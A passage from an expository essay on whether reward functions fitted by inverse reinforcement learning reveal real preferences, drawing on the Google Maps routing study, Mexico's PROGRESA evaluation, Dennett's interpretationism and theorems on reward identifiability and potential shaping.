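Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the difference can be. It has 200 million states. If each road segment led to three possible turns, a table of rewards would have 600 million entries. A table of policies would need that many for each destination, or about 120 quadrillion in all, because the right turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. In the reward function, only the destination changes from trip to trip.

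This is a serious argument for the structural reading. If one set of numbers predicts trips to millions of different places, the trips probably have a common cause. What drivers care about is an obvious candidate, since preferences are supposed to stay fixed while goals and circumstances change. But Friedman's leaves also have a compact description in terms of a goal, even though leaves have no preferences, and this weakens the argument. It still supports some stable regularity across trips, which could lie partly in the roads.

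Barnes and colleagues tested their fitted reward on about 10 million trips from dates they had not used for training. The route with the highest fitted reward counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Choosing the fastest route matched 38.9 percent of car trips worldwide, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 percent. The fitted reward reached 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 15.9 percent over that. For mopeds and scooters, in nine test cities, the share rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent, a relative gain of 24.1 percent.

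These improvements in "route quality" measure agreement with what drivers did, and nobody asked the drivers whether they liked the suggestions. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, so a driver who just followed the directions would count as demonstrating a preference for that route.

The study still provides some evidence about preferences. The fastest route alone matches nearly two fifths of trips, as one would expect if drivers care about time. The more detailed weights are harder to interpret as preferences. In the nine cities, a linear reward based on general road features, such as distance and speed limit, matched 45.5 percent of car trips, against 42.7 percent for the hand-tuned version. Replacing it with a separate parameter for every road segment raised this to 49.3 percent, and combining these parameters with a neural network raised it to 50.3 percent.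 Most of the improvement over the linear reward came from parameters for individual segments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights represent a short list of tastes.

One of these parameters is the reward for a road segment in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private property because it has a gate. The gate is never closed and drivers used the road anyway, so the fitting procedure gave the segment a large positive reward to offset the error. This correction is right for a navigation system, but it doesn't show that drivers value the gate. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn more generally in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors, alternatives that were not really available, and congestion. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that are not users' true preferences.

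The study also found that a reward can give better recommendations but worse forecasts. In the nine cities, the reward with only segment parameters matched more whole routes than the linear reward, though its average log loss was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear one. This is probably because the best route depends only on how the reward ranks the routes, while log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. So the better recommendations can't be attributed to the kind of success that the minimax theorem guarantees.

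### A school subsidy in Mexico

A stricter test is to change something people care about and see whether the estimated preferences predict their response. Tran and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept tests on trips left out of the fitting as evidence of predictive performance, but they ask for interventions, or data whose true parameters are known, to judge whether a method has recovered utilities.

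In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. Total benefits came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To evaluate the program, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the payments' effect without looking at the results. They published the journal version in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

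They fitted their model to data on the control families and to data on the other families from before payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The couple cares about consumption, the number of children, and the children's schooling and help at home.

The main difficulty was that school was free and nobody in the data had ever received money for attending, so a forecaster could not extrapolate from past attendance alone. Todd and Wolpin therefore used children's wages. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, so the wage works like a price. After modeling how families respond to that price, they added the payments to each family's budget, solved the model again and compared the result with what happened in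 the treated villages.

For children aged 12 to 15, among whom the program had most of its effect, the model predicted attendance to within one percentage point of the actual rate, which was about 75 percent for girls and 77 percent for boys. Starting from the treated villages' 1997 data, it predicted that the program would raise girls' attendance by 10.1 percentage points, while the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on how the experiment was analyzed. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly not statistically different from zero. The model did worst on children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment's estimates for this group were imprecise.

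The model was right about the overall response and less reliable about who responded. The result is still impressive, since the model had to predict the effect of a policy that none of its data contained. Todd and Wolpin (2023) explain in a later review, *The Best of Both Worlds*, why random assignment makes such a test hard to pass by luck or by tinkering. The two groups of villages are alike even in ways that nobody measured, so a bad forecast would have to come from an error in the model. Keeping the treated outcomes out of the fitting also guards against the common problem of researchers adjusting a model until it fits. Todd and Wolpin had chosen the form of their utility function partly by how well it fitted.

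Other comparisons have been more mixed. Todd and Wolpin report that a structural model predicted departures from a firm better than a purely statistical one in Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise's (1992) study of a one-time retirement bonus. When Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's occupations, the structural model did better for white-collar jobs and the statistical model for blue-collar jobs.

### Where the credit goes

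A structural model combines hypotheses about which features matter, how the shocks behave, what people believe, how much they discount the future and how much weight they give each feature. These hypotheses yield predictions only in combination. Accurate predictions support the combination, but it may be unclear how much they support the weights in particular.

Suppose the traveler likes highways only because he thinks each stretch improves his chance of finding a parking space. If he doesn't discount the future, the weight of 0.834 equals the value he puts on a space multiplied by the improvement he expects. If he expects 20 percentage points per stretch, a space is worth 4.17 to him, and if he expects 40, it is worth 2.09. His choices among the three routes are the same either way, so a modeler who is wrong about his beliefs will predict those choices perfectly but misjudge how much he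 cares about parking. Some assumptions, called normalizations, cause the same problem even when the modeler knows the traveler's beliefs.

The Google Maps results are not very sensitive to the choice rule either. Barnes and colleagues fitted their largest reward under three accounts of how drivers choose. In the first, drivers weigh every possible path to the destination. In the second, they compare only the best path after each turn. In the third, they weigh all paths for the next ten steps and assume the best path after that. The three models matched 50.1, 49.9 and 50.3 percent of car trips. Because each model has its own fitted reward, these small differences are weak grounds for calling one of those rewards the drivers' own.

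The Mexican model also succeeded despite an error in one of its parts. It overestimated the average wages of working boys by about 10 percent and those of working girls by about 28 percent. The model used wages as the stand-in for the price of school, yet it predicted the program's effect better for girls than for boys. Its success is not evidence for the softmax form in particular, because its shocks were normally distributed and it allowed for three types of household with different preferences.

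For some policies, one can make the forecast without estimating any weights. Todd and Wolpin show this for a welfare payment, and the same algebra applies to a simple school subsidy. Take a family with an income of 12,000 pesos and a child who could earn 6,000. With a subsidy of 2,000, the family has 14,000 if the child attends school and 18,000 if the child works. A family with an income of 14,000 and a child who could earn 4,000 has the same options without a subsidy. To predict what the first family will do with the subsidy, one can look at what families like the second already do. This assumes that families care about what they can consume and not where the money comes from, and that their unseen tastes are unrelated to their incomes and wages. The prediction could fail if, for example, families felt ashamed of taking the payment, and one could not detect that from the control villages.

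The forecast assumes that families value a peso of subsidy the same as a peso of wages, so its success is evidence that they had preferences of roughly this kind. But the forecast could succeed even if the estimates of how much parents care about schooling, consumption or help at home were wrong.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) modeled the same program differently. They used extreme value shocks, left out decisions about having children, and let a peso of subsidy count differently from a peso of wages. Most importantly, their model maximizes each child's utility, whereas Todd and Wolpin's maximizes the parents'. Both models still predicted that moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attend anyway, to the later ones would considerably increase older children's schooling. An official could use either model to decide how to spend the budget, but the models' agreement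 doesn't show whether the weights describe what the parents want or what the child wants.

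## The view that being predicted well is what having preferences means

The forecast and structural readings both assume that a preference is something behind behavior, which the reward weights may or may not measure. The interpretationist reading rejects this assumption and holds that to prefer highways is to behave in ways that others can predict and explain well by supposing that preference, with no further fact about the traveler deciding the matter. On this view, a forecast that is good in the right way would settle what the traveler's preferences are, rather than only provide evidence of them.

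### Preferences as choices

Economists came close to this view in the 1930s. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson observed that economists had stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, and he argued that without the psychology, explaining behavior by utility was circular. Yet he still found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in the latest theories. His alternative, now called revealed preference, starts from purchases. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The theory requires only that the same person not reveal the opposite preference at other prices.

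Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave an especially radical defense of this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016) summarize it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* as the view that only choices may test an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that when brain scans or interviews inspire a change to a theory, the change either predicts new choices, in which case choices can test it, or predicts none and is "vacuous." By this standard, whether the traveler's detours have unseen reasons or are mistakes is a real question only because a further choice could help answer it. He should turn down the app that always picks two stretches if he has reasons, and accept it if he makes mistakes and knows it.

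The traveler takes different routes on different mornings, even when all three are open. Under the simplest form of revealed preference, his choice on Tuesday reveals a preference that contradicts the one he revealed on Monday. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, want economists to drop naive notions of revealed preference. They turn instead to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose account allows for noise.

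### Patterns that shorten the record

When you take what Dennett calls the intentional stance toward something, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it should believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. You could instead apply the laws of physics, or assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, but this is often hopeless. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict from the intentional stance that they will duck, but nobody could predict this by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

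Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern in data is really there. His example is a picture of five black bars made from 900 black and white dots, some of them printed wrongly. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the wrong dots usually takes fewer, but with enough wrong dots this description is no longer shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found that description.

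Dennett's test is easy to apply to the MCE model, because log loss measures message length. Recording which of three routes the traveler took requires 1.58 bits per trip without a model and 1.30 with the MCE forecast. Over a thousand trips, the forecast saves about 285 bits, far more than are needed to record the weight of 0.834, so the pattern is real by this test.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs and desires are real only if the same pattern exists, more cleanly, in structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees because he thinks many small processes can add up to an orderly pattern that none of them contains, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them anywhere. He also denies that this means beliefs and desires cause nothing. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best way to predict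 this is to ask what people who see the sign will come to believe. For Dennett, finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a cause. Forecasting and explaining are therefore much closer on this reading than on the other two, and if a liking for highways predicts the traveler's turns in this way, it also explains them.

Robert Nozick objected that a being able to calculate every physical event might have no use for such patterns. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply that this being would still miss something real.

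### Preferences as mental states

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental phenomena, comparable in status to electrons, against behaviorism, which treats them as redescriptions of behavior. They think economists who appeal to revealed preference often confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains to go on, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise insist on using only choices as evidence and still have a theory about minds. Dietrich and List also argue that the best theories of decision-making contain functions that play the role of preferences, and that scientists should provisionally accept whatever their best theories presuppose.

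Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. A reward that depends only on size can't fit them either, because the MCE odds between two apples stay the same when a third is removed. The guest may like big apples but think it rude to take the largest, or may just like the second largest. A modeler could write either motive as a reward that fits both choices. Dietrich and List argue that there can still be a fact about which explanation is right, since rival explanations involve different thoughts, would lead to different answers if someone asked, and may predict different choices elsewhere. Sen's guest takes larger apples over smaller ones at home, which is evidence against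 a taste for the second largest.

Daniel Hausman thinks economists already use a mentalist concept of preference. He defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations, which rank alternatives from the person's own point of view, in light of everything relevant to choice except beliefs and constraints. Erik Angner replies in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics doesn't need such an explicit definition. But Hausman has a strong argument that choices alone cannot determine preferences. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, but he wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election.

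These are good objections to the claim that preferences are just choices, but they are weaker against Dennett's view. He attributes beliefs and desires together, and his account allows what people say to count as behavior to be predicted. If someone tells Tony that Pizza Vesuvio is open, he will go there, and Vincent will stay where he is. Hausman himself accepts that a disposition to choose one thing over another, if one believed both were available, is a mentalist preference. So the two sides disagree mainly about explanations that match in everything the person would do or say under any conditions. Dietrich and List would still want to know which one matches the person's actual thinking, while Dennett would say there is no deeper fact to find. Modelers who have only a list of trips have far too little evidence to narrow the explanations this far, and both sides should tell them to collect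 more.

### Two rewards with the same forecast

Suppose each of the traveler's routes has two stretches, each either highway or local road. One model assigns a reward of 0.834 to each highway stretch and zero to each local stretch. Another assigns zero to each highway stretch and −0.834 to each local stretch. The second model's total is 1.668 lower for every route, so both models make the same forecast. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether the traveler likes highways or dislikes local roads.

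An interpretationist could say that both rewards are correct, that neither is, or that only what they share is real. Rejecting both would be odd, because the pattern passes Dennett's test and each reward describes it. Accepting both sounds contradictory, but Donald Davidson, another philosopher in this tradition, offers a helpful comparison. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius at once, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal, because the two scales describe the same facts about temperature and differ only in notation. The comparison therefore supports the third answer, that only what the two rewards share is real. Under both, replacing a local stretch with a highway stretch raises the reward by 0.834.

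Mentalists can accept this answer too. Dietrich and List hold that a theory is committed only to what is present in all its admissible models. They note that many utility functions fit the same choices, and that most economists would say there is no fact about which one is right.

Under this view, we can say that the traveler favors highway over local road, and that each stretch of local road replaced by highway multiplies the odds of a route by 2.303. But we can't conclude that he enjoys highway driving, or that he is better off driving to work than staying home, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all three routes would leave the forecast unchanged. We can conclude even less from longer trips, since potential shaping can move reward from a stretch of highway to the ramp that leads onto it without changing the forecast.

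How much the recovered rewards agree also depends on which situations the modeler considers. The child's two sets of weights, from log loss and the Brier score, agree about the original three snack bags but not about the bag with three apples. Someone who counts only past choices would have to say there is no fact about how many apples a chocolate is worth to the child. Dennett ties beliefs and desires to what a person is disposed to do, so he can say there may be an answer that nobody has found yet.

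### When interpreters disagree

Dennett thinks indeterminacy in interpreting people can be more than a difference in notation. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what Ella will do. Their interpretations of her agree in general but sometimes lead to different bets, and each wins some. If their wins and losses show no pattern that either could use to improve, Dennett says, both have found a real pattern and no deeper fact makes only one of them right.

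Log loss leaves less room for such a stalemate than he suggests. Suppose a commuter can take the highway or a back road, and that rainy and dry mornings are equally common, as are mornings when he is late and when he is on time, in every combination. Jones thinks he avoids the back road in the rain. Brown thinks he takes the highway when he is in a hurry. Each fits an MCE model with one feature, and the table gives their forecasts of how often he takes the highway:

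| Morning | Actual share | Jones | Brown | Average of the two | Model with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy, late | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rainy, on time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry, late | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry, on time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log loss (nats) | | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.509 |

Jones and Brown have the same loss, although they disagree on half of all mornings. The average of their forecasts has a lower loss than either. Because log loss is convex, this holds for any two forecasts that have equal loss and disagree about things that actually happen. Here the model with both features does better still, and a sensible interpretation of it is that the commuter cares about the rain and about being late.

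Dennett could reply, as he does about patterns in general, that a more detailed model is harder to use and that Jones may reasonably keep his simple one. But then Jones and Brown differ in how much detail they want, and the commuter still responds to both conditions.

### Spinners, thermostats and chess players

In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson remarked that physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down a slope as if to minimize a certain integral. An interpretationist seems forced to attribute preferences to the ball, though it has none. The MCE model makes the problem worse because it gives the spinner the same weights as the child, and those weights shorten the record of the spinner's spins as much as they shorten the child's record.

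Dennett's definition provides part of an answer. It requires that the intentional stance be the most efficient way to predict the thing's behavior, in a passage Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). The ball doesn't meet this requirement because the laws of motion predict its path without reference to wants, and the spinner doesn't because a list of sector sizes predicts its behavior just as well. But *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett is sometimes willing to take the stance even toward a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this goes too far. He would allow talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

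Bennett's condition separates the child from the spinner. If the chocolate and the apple switch bags, a child who likes chocolate will reach for the other bag, so the same preference explains two different movements. If someone swaps the chocolate and apple labels on the spinner, the largest sector, now labeled "apple," will still come up 70 percent of the time. The forecast from the reward weights would then have a loss of 1.43 nats, worse than the 1.10 from giving each label a probability of one third. A forecaster who used the sector sizes would still have a loss of 0.80.

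The model's good fit to spinners shows that a good fit in one fixed situation is not enough for a preference, though it doesn't refute the interpretationist reading. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to use that reading to get from the minimax theorem to preferences, because the child and the spinner look the same in the one environment the theorem covers.

Some machines would pass Bennett's test. Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really*, shows that for any person's choices from a finite set of options, someone could build a machine that makes the same choices. If welfare is whatever an individual chooses, as Gul and Pesendorfer propose, the machine has welfare too, and Schipper thinks most economists would find this absurd.

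Dennett does not want to exclude such machines. In *Real Patterns*, he describes a chess player built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Predicting its next move from the rule would require tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but someone who assumes that it is trying to win can look for a good move instead. On the interpretationist reading, this machine prefers checkmate to losing its queen. Schipper's complaint is about welfare, though, and an interpretationist can accept that the machine has this preference while denying that winning would be good for it.

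## How many rewards fit the same behavior

The traveler's two rewards, one for highway stretches and one against local ones, differ by the same amount on every route. But when an action today affects the options available tomorrow, two rewards can predict the same behavior and still disagree about which action is more rewarding. Economists and computer scientists have worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Their theorems assume that the modeler already knows the policy perfectly, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not narrow down the rewards any further.

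### What a policy reveals

Suppose the modeler knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor β. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the logarithms of the probabilities give differences in long-run worth Q:

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The policy therefore shows how much more one action is worth than another in the same state. It doesn't show how much one state is worth compared with another, or how much of an action's worth comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

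Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent facts a policy provides. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. For trips to a single destination on the Google Maps road network, there would be 600 million unknown rewards, but the policy would supply only 400 million independent numbers. Rawat and Rust point out that the gap is even wider if the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs are also unknown.

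With this much freedom, one reward that fits is very easy to find:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Suppose the reward is log π(a | s) and the value V of every future state is zero. Then Q(s, a) is also log π(a | s), and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1, or zero, as supposed. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore π. This holds for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a modeler can get this reward by training a classifier to predict the next action and taking the logarithms of its predicted probabilities, without solving a decision problem.

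*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this reward "myopic" because a demonstrator who had it would never need to look ahead. Suppose a chess player calculates ten moves deep and chooses among the best continuations with some randomness, favoring the stronger ones. A second player who doesn't plan, but enjoys each move in proportion to how often the first player makes it, would play exactly the same way.

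No reward can have a lower expected log loss than the log-policy reward, which is only the forecast probabilities written as logarithms. Every policy with positive probabilities has such a reward, so no pattern of choices could count against a model that allows any reward. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good fit as evidence for a particular reward.

### Potential shaping

Every other reward that fits the policy is a shaped version of the log-policy reward. A potential is a function h that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted expected change in h to the reward:

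r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s), summing over next states s′

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, which lets an engineer add hints to a reward without changing the best behavior. Kang proves the corresponding result for soft-optimal policies. Let Q and V be the solutions of the soft Bellman equations for r. For r_h, try Q(s, a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s):

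r_h(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − h(s′) ] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the first equation holds. The second holds because subtracting h(s) from every exponent in a log-sum-exp subtracts h(s) from the result. With a discount factor below one, the equations have only one bounded solution, so the shifted Q and V must be that solution. The probability of an action is exp(Q − V), and h(s) cancels in the difference.

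For example, suppose someone decides each year whether to spend the next year in the country (state 1) or in the city (state 2). From either state, action L leads to state 1 and action R leads to state 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and R earns a reward of 1 while L earns 0. In both states, R is then worth exactly 1 more than L in the long run, and the person chooses R with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.731.

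Shaping this reward with the potential h = (0, −2) gives L a reward of 0 and R a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −0.8 in state 1. In state 2, L gets 0 − (−2) = 2 and R gets 1 − 1.8 + 2 = 1.2. L's immediate reward is now 0.8 higher than R's in both states. However, R leads to the city, where the reward for either action is 2 higher than in the country. Discounted by one year, that difference is worth 1.8, so R is still ahead by 1 in the long run, and its probability is still 0.731.

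These are two very different people. The first enjoys choosing the city. The second dislikes choosing it but enjoys living there. The table adds three more rewards that imply the same policy:

| | L in state 1 | R in state 1 | L in state 2 | R in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R earns 1, L earns 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped with h = (0, −2) | 0 | −0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Log-policy reward | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
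| Only the current state matters | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Staying put earns 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The person in the last row is indifferent while settled, loves moving to the city and hates moving back.

No rewards outside this family fit. For any reward with policy π, the soft Bellman equations rearrange to

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one of these equations from the other removes log π and leaves only a shaping term, whose potential comes from the difference between the two V functions. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, as Kang recounts, and Cao and colleagues proved it explicitly for demonstrators with an entropy bonus. Both results hold when the environment, discount factor and noise distribution are known.

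Cao and colleagues also show that, for any choice of one number per state, exactly one reward fits the observed policy and makes those numbers the demonstrator's long-run values. So a modeler who wanted to conclude that the person is much better off in the city, or much worse off, could find a reward that supports that conclusion and fits the choices perfectly.

### Where equivalent rewards agree

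Under all five rewards in the table, always taking R gives a discounted total 10 higher than always taking L, from either state. Starting from state 1, for example, the first reward gives 10 for always taking R and 0 for always taking L. The second reward gives −0.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 10 for always taking R and 0 for always taking L.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this in general. Shaping changes the total for every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same as long as the transitions and the discount factor do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining reward leads to the same result in the intended application. The ambiguity from shaping is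 therefore harmless for finding the best policy in the observed environment, but not for deciding whether the person would have been better off starting life in the city, because shaping can change the totals from different starting states by different amounts.

An interpretationist who counts as real only what the fitting rewards have in common would have to say there is no fact about whether a person enjoys choosing the city or living there. That is hard to believe about people, who can often tell us which they enjoy.

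Skalse and colleagues show how much such answers could add. They consider a person who compares short pieces of behavior and prefers each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose the person must compare a single choice of L in state 1 with a single choice of R in state 1, with nothing afterward. Someone with the first reward would prefer R with probability 0.731, and someone with the second with probability 0.310. With enough comparisons of this kind, including comparisons with doing nothing, the modeler could recover the whole reward except for transitions that cannot happen. But people would have to judge a move to the city while ignoring the years there that follow, and it's doubtful that they can.

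### Chance, unreachable states and perfect demonstrators

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the ambiguity is larger. Skalse and colleagues prove that the MCE policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a bridge is open half the time. One driver gets 4 from trying it when it is open and −2 when it is closed, while another gets 1 either way. They will try the bridge equally often, although only the first cares whether it is open.

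When the modeler sees only trajectories, rewards in states the demonstrator could never reach are also completely undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theory to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles, over a fixed number of steps. For bounded rewards, a fixed starting distribution and known transitions, they prove that the demonstrator's trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero. The ambiguity therefore extends beyond small examples with a few discrete states.

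A perfect demonstrator would be even less informative. If someone always takes R, R might earn 1 more than L or 1,000 more. Cao and colleagues note that even a constant reward would fit, since every action would then be optimal. A soft-optimal demonstrator sometimes takes the worse action, and we can infer how much worse that action is from how often they take it. But the accuracy of this inference depends on the assumed form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely follow the assumed model exactly.

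### Restrictions that remove the ambiguity

Knowing when a task ends can narrow the set of rewards that fit the same behavior. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, no chance events, nothing of value after the end, and the same reward function at every step. Under suitable conditions on the environment, the reward is then unique up to a constant.

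In the final year of the example, it no longer matters where the person will live afterward, so the choice directly reveals the immediate rewards. Someone with the first reward still takes R with probability 0.731, but someone with the shaped reward takes it with probability 0.310, because the city no longer offers a later benefit. The choice one year earlier then reveals how the two states compare. Two years of choices from many people who share the reward would be enough.

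Cao and colleagues extend this result to environments with chance events and a known final reward, and they give the exact conditions under which it holds. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. Some environments don't meet these conditions. For example, a commuter's morning and evening trips alternate whatever route he takes, so a bonus for every morning trip would not affect any of his choices.

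If the reward function can change over time, many rewards again fit the same behavior, because the potential can change from step to step as long as it is zero after the last one. The result therefore depends heavily on the final choices and on the assumption that tastes don't change near the end. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot with a fixed task, but it is less reasonable for a commuter, who rarely knows in advance which trip will be the final one.

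Another restriction lets the reward depend only on the current state. In the example, this gives the fourth row of the table, with 1.11 for each year in the city and nothing for the choice itself. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward is unique up to a constant under certain conditions. When there are no chance events, all the states must form a single linked group, where two states are linked if the demonstrator could move to either of them from the same state.

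Unlike most ways of choosing a reward, this restriction can be tested against behavior. If the reward depends only on the state, the advantage of R over L is 0.9 times the difference in value between city and country, wherever the person lives now, so the person should choose R with the same probability in both states. If the person chose R with probability 0.731 in the country but 0.6 in the city, no state-only reward would fit. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the first row of the table also implies equal probabilities.

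### Unique weights can be wrong

Modelers usually restrict the reward to a few chosen features. This often makes the weights unique, as it did for the traveler's 0.834, but it doesn't make them true.

Suppose the mechanic from the 2010 experiment chooses between two repairs. Repair A costs the owner 3 and brings the mechanic a profit of 2, while repair B costs the owner 1 and brings no profit. The mechanic chooses A 73.1 percent of the time, so the log odds are 1. If cost is the only feature, its weight w must satisfy 3w − w = 1, so w = 0.5. The weight is unique and the forecast is perfect, but the positive weight makes the mechanic appear to prefer repairs that cost the owner more. More observations of the same choice would make the estimate of w more precise without correcting that impression.

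The obvious remedy is to add profit as a second feature. The weights must then satisfy

2 × (weight on cost) + 2 × (weight on profit) = 1

This fixes only the sum of the two weights, at 0.5. The mechanic might be indifferent to the owner's costs and put a weight of 0.5 on profit. Or he might dislike costing the owner money, with a weight of −1, but like profit enough to do it anyway, with a weight of 1.5. The original, misleading answer of 0.5 on the owner's costs and 0 on profit also still fits, so adding the omitted feature leaves the weights undetermined.

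The software will still return a single pair of weights. The repairs differ by 2 in both features, so gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.25 each. A small penalty on the squares of the weights leads to nearly the same result. The output would suggest that the mechanic likes the owner's expense exactly as much as his own profit, but that equality is an artifact of the algorithm. To estimate the weights separately, the modeler needs a repair that doesn't raise cost and profit by the same amount, such as an expensive one that earns the mechanic nothing.

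Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a general test for this problem. A change in the weights is undetectable exactly when the resulting change in reward is potential shaping, except on events of probability zero. For the mechanic, cost minus profit is 1 for both repairs, so raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount only adds the same constant to the reward for both repairs.

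The problem can be harder to see when actions have later consequences. In the city example, use two features, one for taking R and one for currently living in the city. The observed policy requires

(weight on taking R) + 0.9 × (weight on living in the city) = 1

The first, second and fourth rows of the table all satisfy this equation, with weights of (1, 0), (−0.8, 2) and (0, 1.11). A modeler who checked whether the two features were correlated within the same year would find no correlation, because the person takes R equally often in both places. The features are still inseparable, because taking R this year is the same as living in the city next year. A modeler who included only one of them would get a unique weight and a perfect forecast, and might never notice that the other feature would fit equally well.

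### Weights are relative to noise

So far, the noise has had a scale of one. If its scale is λ instead, the policy is

π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / λ )

Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves every probability the same. The theorems above avoid this further ambiguity by treating λ as known.

The traveler's weight of 0.834 is therefore measured in units of noise. On the structural reading, its value depends on setting the standard deviation of the unseen shocks to 1.28. If the shocks were ten times as large, the same choices would imply that each stretch of highway is worth 8.34. Suppose another traveler has a weight of 1.668. She may like highways twice as much, or she may like them equally and her errands may matter half as much. Her choices alone can't show which, so we can't conclude from the larger weight that she values highways more.

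Ratios of weights avoid this problem. If the traveler also faces tolls, and the weight on each euro is −0.5, then a stretch of highway is worth 0.834 / 0.5, or about 1.67 euros to him, whatever the scale of the noise. This is a good reason to include money among the features when comparing people. But the ratio is still only as trustworthy as the choice of features, and it can depend on the assumed form of the noise, as in the snack bag example. A value in euros also doesn't settle how much the traveler cares about the highway compared with someone else, since a euro may matter more to one of them.

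### When a normalization is defensible

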